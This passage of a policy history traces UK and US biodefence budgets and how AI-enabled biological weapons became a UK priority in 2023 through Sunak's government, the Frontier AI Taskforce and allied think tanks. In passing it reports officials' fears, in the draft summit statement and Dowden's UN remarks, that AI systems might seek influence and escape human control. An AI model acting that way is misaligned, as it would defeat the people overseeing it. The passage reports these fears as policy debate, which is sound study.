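The usual figure for British spending on biological security, more than £1.5 billion a year, comes from the press release that launched the strategy on 12 June 2023, the UK government's *Dowden*, named after Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister. The money supports work such as identifying new diseases and the 100 Days Mission, a G7 aim of having tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of an outbreak. In the release, the government called the investment unprecedented but did not specify how much of it was new or how much each department received.

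The figure therefore cannot show how much Britain spends on countering biological weapons, but some smaller sums in the July 2026 progress report give a rough idea of the proportions. Over the previous year the government had put more than £5 million into threat-reduction projects in 52 countries and £1.5 million into research on microbial forensics. It had also allocated £15 million from a cross-government security fund to fill gaps in biological security. Its new pandemic strategy, by comparison, had about £1 billion in funding. The smaller sums leave out Dstl's regular budget, so they understate spending on countering weapons, but most of the identifiable money is for natural disease.

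#### Who runs it

Under the strategy, the lead minister reports to Parliament every year. A senior official oversees the strategy until 2030, with support from the Cabinet Office's coordination unit. This official answers to the minister and reports to the Cabinet committee on national security. The chief scientific advisers of several departments form a group that provides technical advice. The strategy also asked this group to bring together an outside board of experts and investors to give the minister and the senior official independent advice and challenge.

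The Cabinet Office leads four of the strategy's 15 outcomes. UKHSA leads three and shares a fourth with the Department of Health and Social Care. The Ministry of Defence leads only one, on microbial forensics. The Counter Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, a joint body of the foreign, defence and trade departments, leads the only outcome that is entirely about weapons.

Most of Britain's expert committees also deal with natural threats. The strategy gives five examples of bodies that assess biological dangers. Two study infectious diseases in people and animals, one covers the safety of work with genetically modified organisms, and one covers plant pests. The fifth, Dstl's hazard assessment team, studies dangerous biological materials and how an attacker might deliver them, and its findings are used in intelligence assessments. This team looks like the specialised core that the small-core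 version requires.

The core still had gaps. In 2023 the government promised an audit of British microbial forensics. By 2026 the laboratories in Dstl's forensics consortium had deployed their first shared tool and drafted common procedures, but they did not expect to declare an initial operating capability until 2027.

#### The new laboratories

The largest investment came after the government had made AI-enabled biological weapons a priority. In its 2025 National Security Strategy, the government announced a plan to link three public laboratory sites, and its *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes the plan. To qualify, a centre must provide something Britain's biosecurity depends on, have an international reputation, and be able to help in an emergency, including with high-containment laboratories, which are built to stop dangerous organisms escaping.

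By July 2026 the government put the cost at £1.83 billion. More than half of this, £1 billion, is for the Animal and Plant Health Agency's site at Weybridge in Surrey. Dstl will get £580 million for a new laboratory at Porton Down. The other £250 million, to be spent during the present Parliament, appears to be for UKHSA's planned site. The government's summary places the site at Harwell, but the rest of the report places UKHSA's new centre at Harlow.

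These construction budgets will take years to spend. The first new facilities at Weybridge should open from 2027 and the whole centre by 2034. In July 2026 the business case for Harlow was still awaiting final approval. The network cannot explain why Britain gave biological misuse such prominence in 2023. It fits the follow-through version of the view, but this support is limited because animal disease and the memory of Covid-19 would justify much of the spending without any concern about AI.

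### How large is American biodefence?

Estimates of American spending vary more than tenfold, depending on what researchers count. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, found $6.69 billion for civilian biodefence in the budget request for the 2014 fiscal year. Only $835 million of it, or 12%, was for programmes whose sole purpose was protecting civilians from deliberate biological attack. These included BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents early, and research on smallpox and anthrax vaccines.

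The other 88% went to programmes that serve several purposes. One helps hospitals cope with surges of patients, which could follow a bombing or an epidemic as well as a biological attack. Sell and Watson excluded programmes that dealt only with pandemic flu or were designed purely to protect soldiers, which keeps the total down.

*The pharmaceuticalisation of security* puts funding for American civilian biodefence research since 2001 at about $79 billion. This appears to be Sell and Watson's total for 2001 to 2014, which covered far more than research and included only $13.9 billion for programmes aimed solely at biodefence.

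The table compares the main estimates with the British figure. The dollar amounts per person are rough because they depend on population estimates for the relevant year and, for Britain, on an exchange rate of about $1.25 to the pound.

| What the figure covers | Year | Total | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| US programmes solely for civilian biodefence | 2014 request | $835 million | $3 |
| US programmes solely for civilian biodefence, including laboratory accidents | 2017 proposal | $1.64 billion | $5 |
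| US civilian biodefence, including programmes with other aims | 2014 request | $6.69 billion | $21 |
| US medical countermeasures at four health agencies | 2025 | $6.7 billion | $20 |
| US health security, including nuclear and chemical threats | 2017 | $12.9 billion | $40 |
| US agencies with a biodefence role, counted whole | 2024 | Over $20 billion | $59 or more |
| UK biological security, all causes | 2023 | £1.5 billion ($1.9 billion) | $28 |

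The $1.64 billion figure for 2017 also covers accidental releases from laboratories, so the increase from $835 million does not mean that spending doubled. Estimates for a single year can also change. Watson and Watson put health security funding for 2017 at $12.9 billion, but *President's Proposed FY2018 Budget Includes Largest Cut to Health Security Programs* (2017), a later analysis by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave $13.71 billion.

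The figure of over $20 billion comes from *Moving Backward on Biodefense?* (Feller, 2025), an article in an insurance trade magazine. It covers the combined budgets of five health and science agencies, most of whose work has nothing to do with biodefence, and Feller gives no source for it. The total is also odd, because the National Institutes of Health alone received $32.3 billion in 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Public Health Service Agencies*. The figure shows the size of the scientific establishment that biodefence can draw on, not the size of the biodefence budget.

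The largest published figure, $66.9 billion, is an estimate of the money needed to develop and stockpile vaccines, drugs and other medical products from 2025 to 2029. It comes from the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), published by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the part of the US health department that prepares for emergencies. ASPR used the amounts Congress had approved for 2025 and the president had requested for 2026. For 2027 to 2029 it used the agencies' own judgement of what they needed, leaving aside competing demands on public money.

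If funding stayed at the level requested for 2026, the agencies would fall $33.5 billion short, about half the total. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which helps companies bring such products to market, accounts for about $27.9 billion of the gap. Its budget would have to rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027. The gap shows how ambitious American planning is, but it is not evidence that the US government spends that much.

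The plan also focuses mainly on natural disease. About 65% of the estimated need is for emerging infections and products that would work against many threats. Pandemic flu is the largest single item, and the agencies rank new respiratory diseases and drug resistance as their highest priorities.

### Comparing the two countries

The closest figures by date are the £1.5 billion that Britain spent on biological security in 2023 and the $6.7 billion that American health agencies received for countermeasures in 2025. The American figure is about three and a half times as large, but the United States has about five times as many people, so the British figure is higher per person, at about $28 compared with $20.

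The British and American totals cover different things, so they are not evidence that Britain has the stronger biodefence. The British total includes protection against animal and plant diseases, which the American one mostly leaves out. The American total covers only medical products for civilians at four agencies. It excludes the defence department's own medical programmes and biosurveillance for military veterans, but includes treatments for chemical, radiation and nuclear injuries. If we instead use the $12.9 billion for all American health security in 2017, the United States spent almost seven times as much as Britain in total and about 40% more per person. But about a fifth of that money was for nuclear and radiological threats, which the British figure does not cover.

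*Anthrax revisited*, a review of what governments learned from the 2001 attacks, states that other wealthy countries followed the American example with budgets orders of magnitude lower. That may well be true of spending on drugs and vaccines against biological weapons, but it is not true of biological security as the British government defines it. The best-supported conclusion is that Britain's biosecurity spending is not small for a country of its size, while its spending on defence against biological weapons is probably much smaller than America's. Neither government publishes figures that would settle the question.

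The two countries differ more clearly in what their spending has produced. By March 2026 BARDA's investments had led to 110 approvals, licences and clearances from the US medicines regulator, and the government can put products into a national stockpile that had a budget of $980 million in 2025. Britain relies mainly on three agencies, two of which work mostly on ordinary disease. Under the version of the readiness thesis that stresses large bureaucracies, we would expect the United States to act first and most forcefully on AI-enabled biological weapons.

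The size of the US establishment also creates coordination problems. Watson and Watson found that nobody in the US government kept a full account of health security programmes, and they recommended a dedicated leader in the White House. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) proposed that the vice president should take political charge, with a senior White House official coordinating policy day to day. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that in 2026 Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations was still complaining of diffuse responsibility and agencies with competing interests.

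By 2023 Britain had committed itself to something close to what the American reformers wanted, with one lead minister, one senior official and a unit at the centre of government. The arrangement was new and had no large budget of its own, but it let someone worried about AI and biology find the right people quickly. If readiness depends on how easily a warning reaches a minister, Britain may have been readier than its spending suggests. This supports the small-core version, though evidence that the unit actually passed on such a warning about AI would make the case stronger.

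### The American cuts since 2025

The second Trump administration has since reduced the American lead. Feller reports that the health department announced plans to cut its staff from 82,000 to 62,000, and that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., ordered a 25% cut at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. At least 430 posts in global disease tracking were lost in early 2025. In August, Kennedy withdrew $500 million from a BARDA programme for mRNA vaccines, which can be quick to adapt to new viruses. In December 2025 the United States was about to leave the World Health Organization, and American scientists would then lose access to some outbreak data and virus samples.

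Some of the planned reorganisation did not last or went less far than first reported. Feller wrote that the CDC had absorbed ASPR, but in July 2026 ASPR was still publishing budgets under its own name and listing the CDC as a separate agency. The CDC gave about 1,300 people notice in October 2025 and withdrew 700 of the notices a day later. The administration defended the changes as a way to save $1.8 billion a year and concentrate on chronic disease. ASPR told Feller it was still working across government against biological threats.

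The president's 2026 request kept total funding for medical countermeasures at about $6.7 billion, almost unchanged from the 2025 budget. BARDA's share would fall from about $2.1 billion to $1.8 billion and the stockpile's from $980 million to $750 million, while the National Institutes of Health, which pays for earlier research, would gain more than $600 million. Congress may have decided otherwise, but if these changes went through, the United States would be investing more in discovering new treatments and less in having them ready to use.

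These cuts came too late to affect what either country did in 2023, but they provide another test of the large-bureaucracy version. If big agencies are what keep AI-enabled biological weapons on a government's agenda, American attention to the subject should weaken as those agencies lose staff. If it stays strong, the concern must have other sources, such as AI companies or the White House.

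## The view that Sunak and Downing Street set the priority

British AI policy in 2023 fits Kingdon's view that elected politicians have the most influence over which subjects a government takes up. In the spring, Rishi Sunak's government talked about AI mainly as a source of economic growth. By November it had hosted the Bletchley summit and founded AISI. Britain's biodefence laboratories and agencies changed little in those months, so they cannot easily explain the shift. But Sunak's interest in AI safety had grown a great deal, and as prime minister he could act on it at once.

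### From growth to safety, March to June 2023

In the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, published on 29 March 2023, ministers proposed that existing regulators write rules for AI in their own fields and that a new central function monitor risks across the economy. In its response, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge welcomed the promise that this function would cover "high impact but low probability" risks. The government's two examples were the existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work, and the risk that AI posed to biosecurity.

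Biosecurity was therefore in the government's AI policy before Sunak took up AI safety in public. But in March it was only an example of something to monitor, in a paper whose main purpose was to encourage innovation.

Growth was also the main theme on 24 April, when Sunak and Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are large AI models, trained on huge amounts of data, that can do many different tasks. According to the UK Government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into AI infrastructure and buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also promised work on safety and reliability, partly so that businesses and the public would trust the technology enough to use it, but they did not mention weapons.

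On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK Government, 2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Biological weapons could fall under national security or existential threats, but the statement does not mention them. The companies agreed to work with the taskforce, which the government now expected to develop approaches to AI safety that other countries could draw on.

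In June the government announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. On 18 June the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named Hogarth, an investor, as the taskforce's chair and made safety research before the summit a key focus of his first months. The three companies had also promised the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks, listed heightened concern about AI's risks to society among the main developments since March.

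In eight weeks, a body that ministers had set up largely to spread AI through the economy became the centre of a safety programme. It had the same £100 million, and Parliament had passed no new law. The prime minister and his staff had given it a different job, which is the best evidence that they set the priority.

The release of ChatGPT may also explain the timing. OpenAI released it in November 2022, about a month after Sunak took office, so any prime minister might have become interested in AI around then. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, wrote that the chatbot had made policymakers around the world consider whether to regulate the technology. ChatGPT can therefore explain why so many governments paid attention to AI in 2023, but not why the British government was the first to call a summit on AI safety, which Sunak's role can explain.

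### The turn to biological weapons

Biological weapons became prominent in September, when biosecurity was the only example of a dangerous capability in the summit's aims. By then the government had begun to call the taskforce's subject frontier AI. When the University of Birmingham announced that one of its academics had joined, it wrote that the taskforce would focus on systems that could pose significant risks to public safety and global security.

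*No 10 To Warn About Risks Of Using AI In Bioweapon Creation* (Stacey and Milmo, 2023), published in The Guardian on 25 September, reported growing concern in Downing Street. Some people around Sunak feared that AI would soon be powerful enough to help individuals make biological weapons. British officials were travelling the world to win support for a joint statement on rogue actors who might use AI to kill on a large scale, and Stacey and Milmo expected this danger to dominate the summit.

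This is the most direct public evidence that people inside No 10 were concerned about biological weapons. However, the report attributes the fear to people around the prime minister, not to Sunak himself, and they had other worries too. Three days earlier his deputy, Oliver Dowden, had told the United Nations that the summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines", according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023). Dowden had launched the Biological Security Strategy in June, so he knew biosecurity well, but he was also warning about a quite different danger.

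By mid-October, a draft summit statement included both concerns. In the parts that Fortune (2023) published, the most significant risks came from intentional misuse and from AI systems that might seek more influence and escape human control.

### The Royal Society speech and the papers behind it

In his main speech on AI, given on 26 October at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, Sunak began his list of dangers with the possibility that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Next came terrorists, then criminals who might use AI for cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and last the loss of all control over AI. He quoted a statement in which hundreds of AI experts had compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but said that people should not lose sleep over that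 risk now and that some experts thought it would never happen.

In the speech, Sunak also argued for a public institute. Companies had been the only ones testing their own models, he said, and should not be marking their own homework. He claimed that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He would not rush to regulate, because ministers could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Testing was his alternative to legislation, and the danger of weapons was a particularly strong reason for the state to do it. A university or a charity can study whether a chatbot is biased, but the public would expect the state to find out whether one could help a terrorist.

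In his speech, Sunak said he had taken the highly unusual step of publishing the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, and called the analysis a "stark warning". The press release for the speech, the UK Government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023), introduced three papers that were less alarming about biological weapons than the speech was.

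*Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, the UK Government paper that drew on intelligence, judged that digital risks such as cyberattacks, fraud and impersonation were the most likely to occur and would have the greatest impact up to 2025. Of the six significant risks it described, help with weapons came last, after cyberattacks, new digital vulnerabilities, loss of trust in information, political influence and careless use of AI in critical systems. The paper accepted that AI could assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks, but said an attacker would still have to acquire components, equipment and practical skill that people learn only by doing. These barriers had been falling, and AI might make them fall faster. Even so, the paper judged it almost certain (a probability of at least 95% on its scale) that the need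 for physical supplies would continue to hold back sophisticated attacks by terrorists.

The main discussion paper, the UK Government's *Frontier AI*, gave biology and chemistry more prominence, putting them first in its chapter on misuse, ahead of cyberattacks and disinformation. But the chapter was cautious about the evidence. Experts disagreed about the size of the danger, and the effect of existing systems was "still limited". It was also unclear whether a chatbot gave people anything they could not get from a web search, because researchers had not yet run studies comparing the two. So the government had no measurement of uplift when the prime minister put these weapons at the top of his list.

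The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, wrote the third paper, the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The office consulted more than 50 experts and found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems, although many of the experts considered one highly unlikely. The work ran from April to September 2023, so it began before Sunak met the heads of the AI companies, though No 10 may have asked for it.

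Sunak's order was almost the reverse of the one in the intelligence-based paper. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the officials were judging likelihood and impact over about eighteen months, while Sunak was describing how bad things could get if governments failed. The misuse chapter in the discussion paper may also have suggested his order. But his officials had given him better evidence for opening with cyberattacks or fraud, and he still opened with weapons. If the intelligence agencies had been pushing the subject, they would probably have ranked it higher in their assessment. Sunak and his speechwriters seem to have made the choice themselves.

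### What a prime minister can do quickly

A British prime minister can reorganise Whitehall without asking Parliament, as Sunak did when he created DSIT and Burnham did when he broke it up, whereas an American president needs Congress to create or abolish a department. A prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons can also usually count on MPs to approve the government's spending, so Sunak could announce £100 million for a taskforce and expect to have it. In the United States, Congress decides how much each agency gets, and it often departs from what the president requests.

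The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so its chair did not have to win over layers of officials before a proposal reached someone who could approve it. The small size of the British establishment probably helped. In the United States, a new programme on AI and biological weapons would have to fit among the ten departments and agencies that already work on health security, several of which might claim the subject, whereas few British bodies had any claim to it. A prime minister may meet less resistance in taking up a biological threat when the country has less biodefence, which is the opposite of what the large-bureaucracy version of the readiness thesis predicts.

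The contrast is easy to exaggerate, because President Joe Biden also moved fast that autumn. Two days before the summit he signed an executive order requiring companies to notify the federal government when they trained potentially dangerous models, and to share the results of safety tests before publishing them. On the summit's first day Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI safety institute, six days after Sunak had announced the British one. As Perrigo noted, these steps threatened to overshadow Britain's claim to lead on AI safety. They also went further in one respect, because Biden's order was compulsory while Sunak relied on companies' consent. On the summit's second day Sunak presented an agreement on early access to models as its main achievement, but he did not explain how it differed from what the three companies had promised in June.

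A president can also invite other governments to a summit at any time. Sunak's advantage was that he was willing to put his time and reputation into one. At the end of the meeting, Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, told delegates that he had called it because leaders have a duty to address AI's dangers. He also described creating the two institutes as a decision he had taken with Harris. His claim to credit seems fair, because no department or agency had publicly asked for a summit on AI safety.

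### The lessons of Covid-19

Sunak's government modelled its AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had ordered Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 before anyone knew which of them would work. The government cited that success as its model in both April and June 2023. In June it promised the AI taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority", so that its chair could make decisions without waiting for the usual approvals. Kate Bingham, who chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, was a venture capitalist who reported to the prime minister. Hogarth, the AI taskforce's chair, was also an investor from outside government with direct access to Downing Street.

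The comparison is limited because the Vaccine Taskforce had a clear goal, obtaining vaccines that worked, and could offer companies large orders. The AI taskforce had several goals, including growth, better public services and safety, and it needed companies to let it examine their products. Covid-19 also explains the AI taskforce's form better than its subject, because the government had already adopted the vaccine model in April, when the taskforce's purpose was mainly to spread AI through public services.

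The pandemic may also have made ministers more willing to prepare for unlikely disasters. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, written for the Institute for Government, a London think tank, Gill (2023) agreed that governments should attend to unlikely but high-impact risks, citing Covid-19 as an example. He warned that Sunak's legacy would suffer if people later decided he had overreacted.

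Sunak was chancellor for most of the pandemic, and many scientists later criticised his scheme to subsidise restaurant meals in the summer of 2020 because it brought people together indoors. Heale (2023), in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI*, recalled that one scientist had nicknamed him "Dr Death", and thought that parts of the October speech had earned him the name "Dr Doom". His pandemic record may have made Sunak want to show that he took the next catastrophe seriously, but this is a guess, and his speeches offer little support for it. He did not mention Covid-19 at the Royal Society or in his closing speech at Bletchley, and he referred to pandemics only when quoting the experts' statement on extinction.

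### Why Sunak wanted the issue

Gill thought Sunak might have decided, with perhaps less than a year left in office, that leading the world's response to AI was his best chance of a lasting legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But he also thought people should take Sunak at his word, because a summit on AI was unlikely to win votes. This is a good argument that Sunak was sincere, since a prime minister who was far behind in the polls and wanted only to recover would have chosen an issue that more voters cared about.

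Britain's place in the world after Brexit was another motive. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, a sequel published after the summit, Gill (2023) wrote that Britain, having left the rules-bound European Union, would want to offer a flexible alternative to it. He doubted that Britain's influence would last, since most leading AI companies are American and Britain no longer belongs to the larger trading bloc. He also mentioned, without endorsing it, some commentators' suggestion that Sunak was hoping for a later job in Silicon Valley.

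Sunak also had an economic motive. At the Royal Society he argued that "the future of AI is safe AI", and that a country that led on safety would attract jobs and investment. On the eve of the summit Donelan told technology executives that the biggest risk was missing out on what AI could offer, and that the health service would not adopt AI if people became too frightened. The discussion paper similarly described the overarching risk as a loss of public trust, which would deny people the benefits of the technology.

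Britain could fill a gap in AI diplomacy, because no international meeting had yet concentrated on the most advanced models. The European Union was writing its own law, and other international bodies were already discussing bias and misinformation. Sunak told delegates at Bletchley that until that week the world had not even had a shared understanding of the risks. The wish to fill this gap best explains the summit's subjects, because a host looking for topics that others had not taken up would be drawn to misuse and loss of control. Legacy, Brexit and investment could equally have motivated a summit on AI and jobs.

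### Why biology?

The chronology explains why the safety of advanced AI became a priority so quickly, but it does much less to explain why biological weapons became the leading example. If Sunak had been just as interested in AI safety but his staff had advised him to talk mainly about hacking, the taskforce, summit, institute and speech could all have gone ahead in the same way. The intelligence-based paper would have supported him better. He could also have chosen less speculative dangers. Computer Weekly reported critics' complaint that he had put speculative risks ahead of the harm AI was already doing.

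The simplest reply, which is plausible but incomplete, is that biological weapons are easy to picture. People who had just lived through a pandemic already knew why a new pathogen would be frightening, whereas an AI system that escapes human control can sound like science fiction. But Covid-19 did not begin as an attack, and Britons had also experienced a serious cyberattack in 2017, when WannaCry disrupted hospitals across England.

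A better reply is that no mainstream politician defends biological weapons, so Sunak could raise the subject without starting a dispute with Labour, which kept it as a priority after taking office in 2024. Bias and misinformation are much more divisive because they quickly lead to arguments about race, free speech and who decides what is true.

The same advantage applied abroad. Sunak had staked a good deal on persuading China to attend and sign a declaration, and China and the United States both belong to the treaty that bans biological weapons. Hacking was more delicate because Britain had publicly accused Chinese state-backed hackers of attacking Microsoft's email servers in 2021. In October 2023 the government described the summit's concern as misuse by "non-state actors", which avoided accusing any guest. But hacking stayed on the agenda and in the Bletchley Declaration, so diplomacy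 did not require Sunak to put biology first.

Biological weapons also helped Sunak to justify a new public body. In autumn 2023 an article in The Conversation argued that understanding the inner workings of AI systems would take sustained investment in testing by national authorities, and that neither the authorities nor the capabilities yet existed. If that was right, Sunak was making the case for a new institution. Biological weapons were a matter of national security, which gave him an argument to put to people who would otherwise have left testing to companies or universities.

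These replies give good reasons for Downing Street to choose biological weapons as a priority once somebody had suggested them, but they do not explain where the suggestion came from. The March white paper contained the idea months before Sunak spoke about it. *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that on 5 June his adviser Matt Clifford told TalkTV that even the short-term risks of AI were "pretty scary", and gave cyber and biological weapons as examples. That was three months before biosecurity appeared in the summit's aims and almost five months before the Royal Society speech. Sunak's authority could make biological misuse a national priority within months, but people who advised him were worried about it before he spoke publicly.

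## The view that advisers, think tanks and AI companies brought the idea in

Matt Clifford was warning about AI and biological weapons months before Sunak mentioned them in a speech. On this explanation, he and others brought the idea into government from outside. After ChatGPT appeared, ministers needed people who understood the new models and had almost none of their own. They turned to investors, AI researchers and think tanks, some of whom had spent years worrying about many kinds of catastrophe and brought those concerns with them.

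This view's strongest point is that it can explain why biology became a priority. In Whitehall, AI belonged to a technology department, while several other departments dealt with dangerous pathogens. People at a few think tanks in London, Oxford and Cambridge worked on both subjects, often with money from the same donors, and saw each as a way that technology could kill enormous numbers of people. To them, a chatbot that might help someone make a virus was an obvious worry. The same groups also feared losing control of AI, so this view can account for that concern too, which the readiness thesis struggles to explain.

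### Two investors

Neither of the two outsiders who did most to shape the 2023 agenda came from biosecurity. Clifford was the chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and connects them with investors. He also chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds research and invention. In 2023 he advised Sunak on the AI taskforce, became vice-chair of its advisory board and was one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit until the week after it.

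Clifford gave his warning in a television interview on 5 June. He told TalkTV that people could already "use AI today to create new recipes for bio weapons", and that within two years he expected models that could lead to the deaths of "many humans – not all humans", as The Irish Times reported. He later said that the headlines had misrepresented him. He had a point, because he had treated human extinction as a separate question and had called two years the "bullish end of the spectrum" for AI that surpasses human intelligence. But he had said that weapons made with AI's help could kill many people within two years.

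By November he was more careful. Six days after the summit, he told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it was an open question whether models could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish, and that the risk from existing models was "relatively low" (*Oral evidence*, 2023). But he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had taken between 10 and 100 times as much investment as GPT-4, which had reportedly cost about $60 million to train. He argued that nobody, including their makers, could say beforehand what those models would be able to do in a particular field, and that almost anyone would be able to use them once they were released.

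This is an investor's argument that infers capability from spending and does not rely on any finding from biology. That may be why the case for urgency at Bletchley depended so heavily on a forecast. The argument applies equally to any dangerous skill a model might acquire, so it cannot by itself explain why Clifford chose weapons as his example.

In April 2023, before he was appointed to chair the taskforce, Ian Hogarth wrote a widely read Financial Times article warning that a race to "God-like AI" could end in the destruction of the human race. Politico's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* (2023), by Laurie Clarke, reports that he later told the Financial Times he was very worried about biosecurity risks, such as AI systems designing new viruses, and about AI-powered cyberattacks. He had invested in Anthropic, whose models the taskforce hoped to examine, and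 in Faculty, a British AI company that later won a taskforce contract. The government said its normal rules on conflicts of interest covered all the taskforce's appointments.

In September Hogarth wrote that without independent tests AI companies would be "marking their own homework", and Sunak used the same expression at the Royal Society seven weeks later. The phrase is common in Britain, so this is only weak evidence that Hogarth influenced him. Hogarth also borrowed from Sunak, closing his October report with the prime minister's line that the future of AI is safe AI.

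### The taskforce's advisers, staff and partners

In its first progress report, published on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of its advisory board.

| Adviser | Position in September 2023 | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor in Montreal and founder of the Mila research institute | Deep learning, the technique behind modern AI |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of the Alignment Research Centre | AI alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend; formerly at OpenAI |
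| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser | Civil service work on security, online harms and crime |
| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ | Intelligence, including work against terrorists and cybercriminals |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Technology entrepreneur and investor |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | General practice |
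| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the board | Investment in technology companies |

The three security officials must have known something about biological weapons, but none of the seven was a biosecurity specialist. Stokes-Lampard, a doctor, came closest, but Hogarth had invited her to speak about everyday uses of AI such as diagnosis.

The first researchers also came from AI. Hogarth wrote that in June 2023 only one person at DSIT, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had experience of frontier AI research. Rajkumar had paused his doctorate to join in April, and Hogarth said he had "materially influenced" many of Britain's efforts on frontier AI safety. Rajkumar's doctoral supervisor at Cambridge, David Krueger, helped the taskforce plan its research, and Yarin Gal, a machine learning specialist at Oxford, became research director.

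Two of the administrators had worked on Covid-19. Ollie Ilott, the taskforce's director, came from Sunak's private office and had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Its head of safety, Nate Burnikell, had served on the government's Covid-19 Taskforce, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Seeing what a pandemic does to a government may have made them receptive to warnings about engineered viruses, although neither was an expert on weapons.

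The taskforce got its specialist knowledge from partners. The first group, in September, included RAND, an American research organisation that later studied whether AI helps people plan biological attacks, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm. Heidy Khlaaf led Trail of Bits' work for the taskforce and later argued that evaluators needed more distance from industry.

In October the taskforce contracted three more companies to study how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields and how well existing safeguards worked, according to SystemTek's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). Faculty would examine how much a language model could help a novice with bad intentions, and Gryphon Scientific brought expertise in the life sciences, as CFOtech UK reported. By the end of the month the taskforce had 11 partners, and Hogarth's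 *Second progress report* (2023) listed biosecurity first among the subjects they covered.

Gryphon was an American company with offices in Maryland. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's procurement website, lists a contract for twelve weeks of its work from January 2024, worth £392,487 after DSIT raised the price by half. Britain was buying American expertise, as the large-bureaucracy version of the readiness thesis would predict for a country with a small biodefence establishment. But it did so after the summit's aims had singled out biosecurity, so Gryphon cannot have given ministers the idea.

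The claim that advisers with biosecurity backgrounds made AI-enabled biological weapons a priority is therefore wrong about the people who set the agenda in 2023. It is partly true of that autumn, when the taskforce hired outside specialists, and much more accurate after that. AISI tested publicly available models on chemistry and biology in April 2024, but the research leaders it named in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) all specialised in AI, AI governance or human cognition.

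Sophie Rose is the clearest case of a biosecurity specialist in charge. She trained in infectious disease epidemiology, worked as a disease modeller and held a fellowship at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States. She was still at CLTR, the think tank on extreme risks, at the end of April 2024, but by October 2025 AISI was naming her in job advertisements as the lead for its chemical and biological work. Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, contributed to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to his undated European Leadership Network biography, he had also advised the Cabinet Office on biological security and Google DeepMind on biosecurity. AISI wrote in a 2026 advertisement that its chemical and biological team included virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts.

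These appointments help to explain how the UK followed through, but they came too late to explain why it chose this priority in the first place. However, Rose and Sandbrink had worked in the field before they joined, and the groups they came from had been talking to government for years.

### A network that worked on both AI and biosecurity

Many of these groups had links to effective altruism, a movement that began in Oxford with the question of how charitable donations could do the most good. Some of its members came to think the answer was to prevent disasters that might kill a large part of humanity, including pandemics and accidents with advanced AI.

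CLTR linked AI and biosecurity more directly than any other British think tank. Former civil servants founded it in 2020. It had teams on AI, led by Jess Whittlestone; biosecurity, led by Cassidy Nelson; and how governments manage risk. Its staff later included Richard Moulange, who worked specifically on AI and biosecurity. He had studied at Cambridge and spent a summer at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group founded at Oxford, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Richard Moulange*.

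CLTR was one of several such organisations. CSER at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandbrink had been a researcher, also worked on both AI and biosecurity. People moved between them. Whittlestone had been a senior researcher at Cambridge before she joined CLTR. Jade Leung had co-founded GovAI before she joined the taskforce from OpenAI in October 2023, according to The AI Summit London's *Jade Leung*.

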